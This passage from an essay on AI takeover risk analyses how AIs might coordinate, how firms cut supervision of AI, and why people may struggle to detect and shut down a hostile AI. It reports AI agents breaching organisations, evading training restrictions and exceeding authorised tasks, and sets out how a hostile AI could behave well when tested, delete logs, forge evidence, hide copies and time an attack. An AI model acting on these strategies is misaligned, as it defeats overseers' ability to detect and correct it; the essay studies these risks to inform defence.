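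The investigation's transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Anyone who uses an AI to monitor a copy of itself will face the same difficulty.

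### Experiments on models from different developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses simple games to compare 25 models from different companies. Which company had trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The models differed much less in strategic skill.

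*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model's developer mattered more than whether the model was old or new. Part of the difference between developers might come from coding ability, because each company's model devised the strategies and also coded them. The study leaves open what would happen in a population that mixed models from different companies.

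These results give Drexler's idea some support, since models from different companies seem to behave differently. But AIs don't have to be alike to make a deal. All 25 models in the first study coordinated fairly well, at rates between 62% and 85%. The models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained, so a model that readily cooperates may still demand a large share.

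Greater reasoning ability may make models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found this in public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that the organiser multiplies and shares equally. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each dollar paid in returns 40 cents to every player, so the group gains 60 cents but the player who paid loses 60.

AIs that leave the work to others would be bad at conspiring, but they would also be bad at policing one another. If one AI robbed people, the others might all want it punished, but each might hope that another would do it. Assadi's argument depends on AIs being selfish enough to fear for their own property and cooperative enough to defend someone else's.

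Cooperation can also depend on who the opponent is. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small models in repeated games and found that competition between groups helped sustain cooperation in two of the models. Rivalry might unite AIs if they saw people as the opposing group, but it could divide them if the main rivalries were between mixed groups of people and AIs. Assadi expects a division between AIs and people to become more likely if people deny AIs any rights, and he notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

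These results are weak evidence about how AIs would behave in a takeover, because the models were playing for points in simple games and none stood to lose property or its existence.

### Rival conquerors

Rivals can restrain an AI only while they are nearly its equals. Assadi estimates a 5% to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software. In the model he uses, an explosion happens if doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that AI research has recently met this condition. He expects lower returns during an explosion because the AIs would not have time to build many more chips and would have to generate all their own data.

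He last edited his essay in January 2026. Christiano has since put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds. That estimate makes 5% to 10% look low, although it isn't for quite the same event.

Even well-matched rival AIs could make an attack on people more likely, because each might fear that another would strike first. Cortés had good reason to hurry, since other Spaniards wanted Mexico too. Waiting for a larger army would have made him safer against the Aztecs but more likely to lose Mexico to someone else.

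Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of defeating people if it attacks now and an 80% chance if it waits a year. Each of its rivals independently has a 20% chance of seizing control during that year, in which case the AI gets nothing.

| Number of rivals | Chance that none seizes control first | Chance of winning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 41% |
| 5 | 33% | 26% |

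With three rivals the AI still does better by waiting, but with five it does better by attacking now. Competition would therefore lead to an earlier, weaker attack. People would have a 70% chance of defeating it, and a failed attack might frighten governments into acting. But if five AIs each attacked and the odds never changed, people would have only a 17% chance of defeating all five.

The example leaves out the option of peace. An AI that owned property and expected to keep it would have something to lose by attacking, which is why Assadi and Barnett think legal rights would help. But rights would restrain an AI less if it expected a rival to take over and ignore the law.

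A war among AIs might not spare people who stayed out of it. Each side would have reason to cut off the other's electricity and communications, which people also need. Belgium was neutral in 1914, but Germany invaded it because it lay on the way to France. Neutral cities could similarly be harmed in a war over data centres and power grids.

People might do better as allies. An AI that was losing could offer them good terms in return for electricity, land or soldiers, as Cortés did with Tlaxcala. In Thompson's model, people also gain some protection when they can move to a rival AI's territory. Their prospects would be much better if one of the powerful AIs were loyal to them, because it would want to expose conspiracies and enforce human claims even when it gained nothing by doing so. If every AI were only using people to win, people would keep their bargaining power only while the war was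 close. The winner would have no rivals left to fear, and so no selfish reason to keep its promises.

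## How competing firms and states could hand over control

Competing firms and governments could also hand control to AI without being attacked. A firm gains by giving an AI more of its work and spending less on checking that work. If its competitors do the same, they may all end up relying on systems that none of them can switch off without serious losses. Trading with an AI can give it a reason to keep the peace, but can also make people depend on it.

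In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small decisions to replace human work with AI. This might not count as an AI takeover at first, since the AIs could be doing what their owners asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

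This argument does not require anyone to start a war, so a critic cannot answer it by showing that an AI would gain more from trade than from war, or that rival AIs would hold one another back.

### From helping with the work to doing it

Programming shows the early steps most clearly. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before accepting. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

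The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check, and AI took over much of the checking.

| Share of all changes | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |

Some companies go further. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

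He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, although this measure would miss a security flaw that nobody had noticed. But good results also give people a reason to stop checking. Suppose a careful review costs $50 and catches any serious fault, which would otherwise cost $5,000. If one change in 20 has such a fault, the company spends $1,000 on reviews to prevent $5,000 of damage. If only one in 1,000 does, it spends $50,000 to prevent the same damage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a similar finding by Bastani and Cachon, that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes too expensive to get people to oversee it properly.

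This reasoning works for ordinary mistakes. It fails for a misaligned system that behaves well until people stop checking.

Delegation leads to a loss of skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before AI has mastered them. A student who thinks AI will read X-rays in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist. Hospitals could then run short of radiologists and have to rely on AI sooner than they planned. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral in government, where officials delegate decisions because human deliberation looks slow, and then lose the ability to challenge those decisions.

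Switching off an AI becomes more disruptive when people lose the skills to do its work. After using AI to run its cranes for a month, a port could go back to human operators within a day. After ten years, the operators would have retired, and the port might be handling more ships than people could. Switching the AI off would still be possible, but it would leave ships full of food waiting offshore.

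People would lose bargaining power too, because a threat to stop working is useless if nobody needs the work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds in a formal model that people get a larger share of the gains when several AIs compete for their cooperation. But in the same model, the value of that cooperation falls to zero as AIs stop depending on people, no matter how many AIs there are.

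It is hard to measure how far firms have already gone in delegating work to AI. He and colleagues cite surveys in which over 70% of developers say they use AI every day, and one by Google that put adoption among developers at 90% in 2025. In these figures, someone who asks a chatbot a quick question counts the same as someone who hands over a whole project. The share of code that AI writes is a better measure of delegation, but it doesn't show whether the engineers could manage without AI. Most engineers at the company in the study probably could, because they had been doing so two years earlier. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much its engineers could use.

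Layoffs are harder to reverse than a change of tools. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, so such announcements are weak evidence of dependence. A better test would be to switch the AI off for a week and see which work stopped.

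### Why governments and markets serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

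Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which has given many of them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig held back from attacking a huge crowd of protesters, and a month later the East German government opened the Berlin Wall. A government with automated police would not have to worry about disobedience.

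States funded by oil need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues see them as a preview of states funded by taxes on AI. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes.

People might still grow richer under such a government while their influence shrank, unless AI-run businesses priced them out of land and energy.

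This account of why governments serve people has exceptions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was already a well-established one when it found the oil. Most pensioners in rich countries neither work nor fight, yet governments look after them because they vote. Both examples suggest that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But in both, the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who respect the result are people who expect to be old one day. Votes might protect people much less if machines did those jobs.

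### Why each firm cuts supervision

A firm's managers might foresee all this and still cut supervision. Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 10 while people supervise their AI systems. A firm that cuts supervision saves 4, but it also raises the risk of an AI disaster that would hurt both firms. That extra risk costs each firm 3 on average.

| | Firm B supervises | Firm B cuts supervision |
|---|---|---|
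| Firm A supervises | 10 each | A 7, B 11 |
| Firm A cuts supervision | A 11, B 7 | 8 each |

If firm B keeps supervision, firm A earns 11 by cutting its own and 10 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 8 by cutting too and 7 by keeping supervision. A earns more by cutting in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 8 each. They would have earned 10 each if both had kept supervision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm can escape it just by understanding it.

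Firms cut supervision because each keeps all of the saving and bears only part of the risk. If one company owned both firms, it would bear the whole cost of 6 and wouldn't cut supervision to save 4. If ten firms shared the cost equally, each would bear only 0.6 of the 6 it caused. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same pattern in their model of layoffs. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the saving, but other firms bear most of the loss when those workers spend less. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. A real disaster would also hurt many people outside the industry, so even a monopoly might take too much risk.

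Competition is less dangerous if each firm bears its own risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company that plays unsafe advances 1.5 steps along a track instead of one, but each unsafe move raises the chance that it will lose everything it has earned. A selfish company therefore has a good reason to be careful, and real firms would have a similar reason if AI failures mostly ruined whoever caused them.

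Firms may also feel this pressure long before AI can replace people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. This pressure can exist even when nobody has fallen behind. In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), anyone whose output is below the average is penalized. If everyone adopts AI at the same pace, nobody is penalized, but fear of the penalty still leads them to use more AI than would be best for them as a group.

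Governments face a similar choice, and falling behind could mean military defeat. In 2024 an official US commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a US push to get there first might provoke the race the United States fears.

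Military decisions are especially hard to keep under human control because speed matters so much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US command strategy that relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Commanders still give the orders, but they base them on what the AI shows them. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states might even automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

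### Competition as a kind of evolution

Some of the biggest changes in history happened even though hardly anyone would have chosen them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, and the hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

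Assadi describes three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone in the long run. States could also agree not to adopt such practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. Similarly, a country could safely insist on human supervision of AI if it could defend itself against countries that didn't.

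Assadi suggests multiplying the chances that each condition will be absent. Someone who gives an 80% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong agreement given that, and a 60% chance of no strong defensive advantage given both would get about 34%. Assadi treats this as a minimum for the chance that competition decides the future. But it is a minimum only if competition always produces unwelcome results when all three conditions are absent, and sometimes it produces things people like, such as cheaper food. He also acknowledges that rich countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. He thinks they may lose this freedom if growth eventually ends and people become poor again.

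Competition could change the AIs as well as the societies that use them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that evolution tends to favour selfish species and would probably favour selfish AIs. Evolution in this sense requires only that AI systems differ, that people copy some more than others, and that the copies resemble the originals.

Suppose 1% of the AI systems that firms use will break rules when nobody is likely to notice. These systems get slightly better results, so firms buy more of them, and their number grows by 20% a month relative to the honest ones. After about 25 months they would make up half of the systems in use, even if no customer wanted a dishonest AI and no AI was trying to spread.

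But people can also select for good behaviour. Over thousands of years they turned wolves into dogs, largely by keeping the animals that were easiest to live with. Developers can discard a model that lies and train the next one differently. This works best for faults that people can see. An owner knows when a dog bites, but a firm may never find out that its AI broke a rule and hid it, even though the firm will see the better results in its accounts.

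### What could slow the handover

Developers have a strong commercial reason to make AI controllable, because owners want products that follow instructions. But people can lose influence even if every AI obeys its owner. If 1,000 companies each tell an AI to increase profits, and the AIs lobby against labour laws because that is the cheapest way to do it, the owners get what they asked for but workers lose legal protections.

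Legal liability could remove the incentive to cut supervision. If courts made each of the two firms pay for all the harm it caused, cutting supervision would cost a firm 6 and save it 4, so it would keep its supervisors. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the firm is worth. Suppose cutting supervision saves a firm $4 million and creates a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of damage. The average harm is $50 million, but a firm worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $1 million. It still gains by cutting. Compulsory insurance would help, as long as insurers could judge the risk and pay the claims. But nobody could collect after a takeover, and courts don't award damages to citizens on the grounds that their government needs them less than it used to.

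Adoption may also be slow. Even with unlimited AI tools, the company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to approach its target. Developers who adopted AI increased their output by 44% on newer code but by only about 12% on code from before 2022, a gain that could be due to chance. Much of the economy probably resembles the older code, with equipment and habits that don't suit AI. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't remove the reasons to keep delegating. A change that takes 30 years can also be harder to notice than one that takes three.

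Property might protect people's comfort better than their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of these families stayed rich for generations. People who own shares in AI companies could similarly live well while losing their say over what the companies do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment describe effects that reinforce one another, such as wealth buying political influence that brings more wealth, but leave out resistance. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. They might even react to a danger before it arrives, as frightened customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money.

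He is probably right that people would resist. Workers have often fought new machines, and voters can make governments regulate them. But resistance is easiest to organise when many people are already suffering, and by then they may no longer be able to strike. A country that resisted alone would also risk falling behind the others. His objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would win.

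### Whether an AI would still need force

Dependence on AIs could at first make a violent takeover easier, because hostile AIs would already be running power grids and weapons, and fewer soldiers and engineers would be in a position to refuse orders. If AIs then came to make nearly all important decisions, and people had no way to reverse those decisions, a violent takeover would be unnecessary because the AIs would already have control.

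People could still die in large numbers without a war. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict. His estimate is a personal judgement and is unusually high.

Violence may be most likely partway through the handover, when people realise they are losing control and try to take it back. Like Fearon's declining power, they may prefer to fight now because they expect worse terms later. The AIs might resist, and so might the companies and officials who had grown rich by relying on them.

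## Whether people could coordinate a response in time

People who wanted to keep or regain control would have to notice the threat, agree on what it was, decide what to do, act together, and keep acting until the danger had passed. An AI opponent could win by delaying them at any of these steps. If people noticed an attack on Monday and argued until Friday about who was behind it, the attacker would have four days to work undisturbed.

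### From noticing to acting

The first signs of trouble would probably be in a company's private records. Infobae reports that Paul Christiano complains that companies hold the key information about AI progress. A company has commercial reasons to withhold bad news, and its staff may not recognise it as bad. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will need AI systems to check other AI systems. A hostile system could make its development even harder to follow by deleting logs or behaving well whenever it suspected a test.

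The victims of an intrusion may not notice it either. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told a conference about claims that AI agents had entered sensitive systems at Indian organisations and exposed personal data without the organisations noticing, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Such claims are hard to check because an organisation that didn't notice an intrusion has little evidence of it. Turner wants governments to make companies report possible losses of control and to give independent auditors real access to advanced systems.

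Once people had noticed a problem, they would have to agree on its cause. A power cut looks much the same whether the cause is a hostile AI, a foreign government or a bad software update, and an AI could plant evidence for all three. Even a clear warning from inside a laboratory might not convince anyone. In a scenario from Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, researchers object that their experimental probes have found worrying thoughts in a new model. Because the probes always find worrying thoughts, the company spends six more weeks on safety and then releases the model anyway.

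That story is invented, but any test for a rare problem produces false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are plotting against their makers, and a test flags 90% of the plotters and 10% of the innocent models. It will flag nine plotters and 99 innocent models, so only one alarm in 12 is real. A manager who had already investigated several false alarms might well ignore the real one.

A one-in-12 chance of a takeover would justify drastic action, but the official who ordered it would usually turn out to have been wrong. Everyone would see the cancelled operations and lost wages, and nobody could prove that a disaster had been avoided. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would struggle to take work back from AI because they might have no other way of doing it nearly as efficiently, and might be unsure whether anything was going wrong. An AI could make both problems worse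 just by being useful and looking harmless.

Acting together is harder still, because companies and states that fear falling behind have reason to continue while others stop. Gibbs reports Christiano as saying that the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" could lead to a race to the bottom. Christiano is especially worried that the United States might conclude that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology. In the interview with Patel, he said that AI companies' security is too weak to prevent this, so a model that a company held back for safety could well leak or be stolen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts during a pause and should worry more about theft. A hostile AI could help a thief, or send rival governments forged evidence that the other side was violating the pause.

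Restraint also has to last, but it costs money every day, and the memory of whatever frightened people fades. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have good reason to wait. The AI in the Astral Codex Ten scenario waits by behaving like today's systems until people have deployed it everywhere.

### What a week's delay is worth

If an AI thinks 50 times faster than a person, a week's delay gives it the equivalent of almost a year of human thought. It would make much less than a year's progress if it had to wait for factories, shipping or experiments. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Designers who thought 50 times faster would have saved about two days. Manufacturing and trials took another 11 months, and American regulators authorised the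 vaccine on 18 December.

Imagine a hostile project that would take a person 200 days of thought and 10 days of waiting for deliveries.

| Who does the project | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 200 days | 10 days | 210 days |
| An AI 50 times faster | 4 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| An AI 100 times faster | 2 days | 10 days | 12 days |
| An AI 50 times faster, with deliveries taking twice as long | 4 days | 20 days | 24 days |

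People who responded within a week could stop the AI in time, but people who took three weeks would be too late unless the deliveries were slow. Doubling the AI's speed would shorten its attack by only two days, while doubling the delivery time would lengthen it by ten. People may therefore find it easier to slow the physical steps than to speed up their own meetings. For example, they could require checks on anyone who orders synthetic DNA or rents thousands of chips. This wouldn't help against an attack entirely on computers, which the AI could finish in four days.

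People can also make some decisions in advance. After the stock market crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. The rules stopped trading on four days in March 2020 without anyone having to decide at the time. A similar rule could cut a data centre's connection to the internet when its AI systems did something forbidden. An AI that knew the rule would try to stay just within it, so the rule would work better against a sudden attack than a gradual one.

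### Why a widespread system is hard to shut down

In his second Hinton Lecture, Christiano explained why shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. Many people would have to support a shutdown, and BetaKit reports his view that AI could disrupt their efforts to coordinate. It could recruit allies and confuse the public about who was to blame. Anyone who gave up AI would also be vulnerable to companies and countries that kept it. A hospital that depended on AI to schedule operations might resist a shutdown as firmly as the AI did, even if it had no wish to help the AI.

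A nearly complete shutdown might not be enough. If a billion copies of an AI were running and governments switched off 99% of them, ten million would remain. These would probably be running on scattered, weaker computers, and many might not be able to do much. But some could hide until people relaxed, then spread again.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told ERR Novaator in the Estonian report *TI pioneer* that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever AI. He thinks a working off-switch would need a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or delete when it copied itself. He considers it impossible to stop software from spreading, so he wants manufacturers to build safety locks into chips. That would take time to have much effect, because chips already in use would have no lock.

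The best case against Christiano is that AI depends on a few large, visible facilities and companies. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city and take years to build, so they are hard to hide from satellites or power companies. One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines made only by one Dutch company. A government could cut off a data centre's electricity without first persuading every customer that the AI was hostile.

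Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in an interview summarised by Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down if they all agreed to. They would include the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Irving said that none of the company heads want to hear this argument, and that they are willing to act only if others do.

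Even nine people can be hard to bring together. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine would agree would be only 13%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since a company head who refused to stop alone might stop once two competitors had. The first few agreements are therefore much more valuable than the later ones.

Irving and Christiano disagree less than it seems, because slowing development is a different task from shutting down a system that people already use. Governments would have to deal with only the few companies that own enough chips to stop the training of a bigger model, but they might have to reach millions of businesses and anyone who had stolen a copy to stop an existing one. The number of people who must cooperate grows as AI spreads, which is a reason to act early. Both men think we should slow down now.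 Christiano said we may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough", and by slowing down he means not training bigger, smarter models until the safeguards improve.

His case for stopping early would be weaker if AI progressed gradually, because people could improve their ways to slow or stop it along the way. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, expects something closer to gradual progress. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which is less time than most legislatures take to pass a law.

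### Discovery and restraint in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how long the first steps of a response can take, even when the AI systems involved are not trying to take over. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Detailed accounts from OpenAI and outside investigators followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

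OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began. In that time, an AI that thought 50 times faster than a person could do about 15 months' worth of human thinking.

Anthropic took longer to disclose some of its incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Some of the break-ins happened in April, so the public learned of the earliest ones at least three months later. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI published an account of that incident within five days.

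Companies restrained themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

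The first pause became public five weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while the September pause took less than a week. This is encouraging, although a company can pause its own models without persuading anyone else.

Governments also moved quickly, but asked for less. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help the two countries agree on what had happened in an incident, but it doesn't oblige either of them to stop anything. China also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to a Rest of World article linked in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is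 voluntary and no court can enforce it.

By 19 November the restraint on new models looked temporary. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had two new models. Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day. OpenAI's new models came out within eight weeks of its broadest pause, so either the pause was short or the models needed little more training. OpenAI had at least introduced outside evaluators, as it had promised in September, though Mowshowitz calls them only "somewhat embedded".

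By December, some people close to the field had lost patience with official measures. According to Scott (2026) in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now leads the safety organisation LawZero, published an open letter asking workers at leading AI companies to consider leaving. Resignations wouldn't require a treaty or a new law, but they could leave the companies with fewer employees who worry about safety.

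Governments can do more than sign voluntary accords. In June the US government banned Claude Fable, Anthropic's new model, about a week after the company published its safety report. Anthropic had released the next version by 1 September. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the ban badly executed and badly motivated but welcomed it as proof that a government can stop an AI model. In the same discussion, Prakash Narayanan agreed that the government has many ways to use its power but worried that arbitrary bans would make technology workers mistrust it. The ban is good evidence that governments can act quickly, though the task was much easier because the government had to deal with only one company and the model didn't resist.

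### Pandemics, ozone and nuclear weapons

COVID-19 is the most recent example of a fast-growing global danger. Chinese officials reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, 83 days after the first report. A system that thinks 50 times faster than a person would do more than 11 years' worth of human thinking in 83 days.

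Britain responded slowly to COVID-19, but some places acted quickly. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day of the first report. Governments everywhere faced the same virus, so the difference came largely from preparation and political choices. Unlike the virus, a hostile AI could follow a government's plans while officials were still writing them, and could encourage people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

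One of the most successful examples of global cooperation took much longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that a few companies made most of the gases, substitutes were being developed, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

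Like ozone-depleting gases, AI has few producers, but it has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator works nearly as well with a different gas, while a company that gives up its best AI may lose its customers. Even the ozone agreement needed constant checking. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after they published these findings. The delay was tolerable because ozone recovers over decades and the gas could not act to evade control, as an AI might.

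Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can cooperate without trusting one another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. In 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles. They could count each other's missile silos from satellites, and they promised not to interfere with the satellites.

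That same year both countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which was possible because laboratories are much easier to hide than missile silos. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so countries could probably check a limit on them. Software improvements are easier to hide, and a limit on chips would become weaker every time someone found a way to do more with the same number. Arms control agreements can also lapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals did in February 2026.

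The time leaders have to decide may matter as much as treaties. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that no smaller Cold War conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They think this was because the two sides could talk directly, had hours to make decisions and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. They note that these safeguards sometimes barely worked, and they expect AI to leave leaders with less time and worse information.

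Kempkey and colleagues also argue that wars between smaller countries could push armies to rush unreliable AI into use, and that war would make it harder to notice a loss of control, work out its cause and intervene. They call this the most speculative part of their work and acknowledge that AI could also improve monitoring. But wars are common enough to be a real obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

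### Whether a common enemy would unite people

People often expect an attack by machines to unite humanity, as an alien invasion does in films. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt found, mainly from examples in the Middle East, that states usually ally against a threatening power, but that weak states may join it if they have no useful allies or think they can appease it.

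In the Second World War, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany despite deep hostility between them. But Stalin had made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and divided Poland with him, and the Soviet Union joined the alliance only after Germany invaded it in 1941. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria sided with Germany, partly in the hope of gaining territory. The common enemy was obvious by 1940, but each government still considered what it could gain or avoid by making a separate deal.

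Suppose resisting an AI is worth 10 to a country if people win and 0 if they lose. If the AI offers the country something worth 4 to stay out of the fight, and is certain to deliver it, resisting is better only if people have more than a 40% chance of winning. If the country thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI will keep its promise, the offer is worth 2, and resisting is better if people's chance of winning is above 20%.

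The commitment problem that makes peace with an AI difficult also makes it harder for the AI to recruit allies. An AI could get around this by rewarding them in advance, or by treating its first allies well where others could see it. It could also make resistance look hopeless, since each country that gave in would lower the others' chances of winning. Cortés gained allies in a similar way. People would do best to promise one another help early, while the chance of winning still looked good.

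Divisions within countries might matter more than divisions between them. Someone whose business depends on AI has more to lose from a shutdown than someone whose job it replaced. Some people might side with the AI because they believe it governs better than their politicians, and others because they don't believe it is hostile. But people may also turn against AI before any emergency. Arvind Narayanan warned researchers that if they let AI take over much of their work without setting clear limits, the political backlash would be even stronger than the present one. A backlash over jobs could give governments the support they need to limit AI, although it might lead to employment rules that do nothing to stop a takeover.

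### Whether small incidents would teach people in time

Small disasters sometimes prepare people for larger ones. Taiwan's quick response to COVID-19 owed a lot to the SARS outbreak of 2003, which killed dozens of people there. South Korea had a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 and changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests sooner. In both places, people had seen hospitals struggle, and officials had clear failures to correct.

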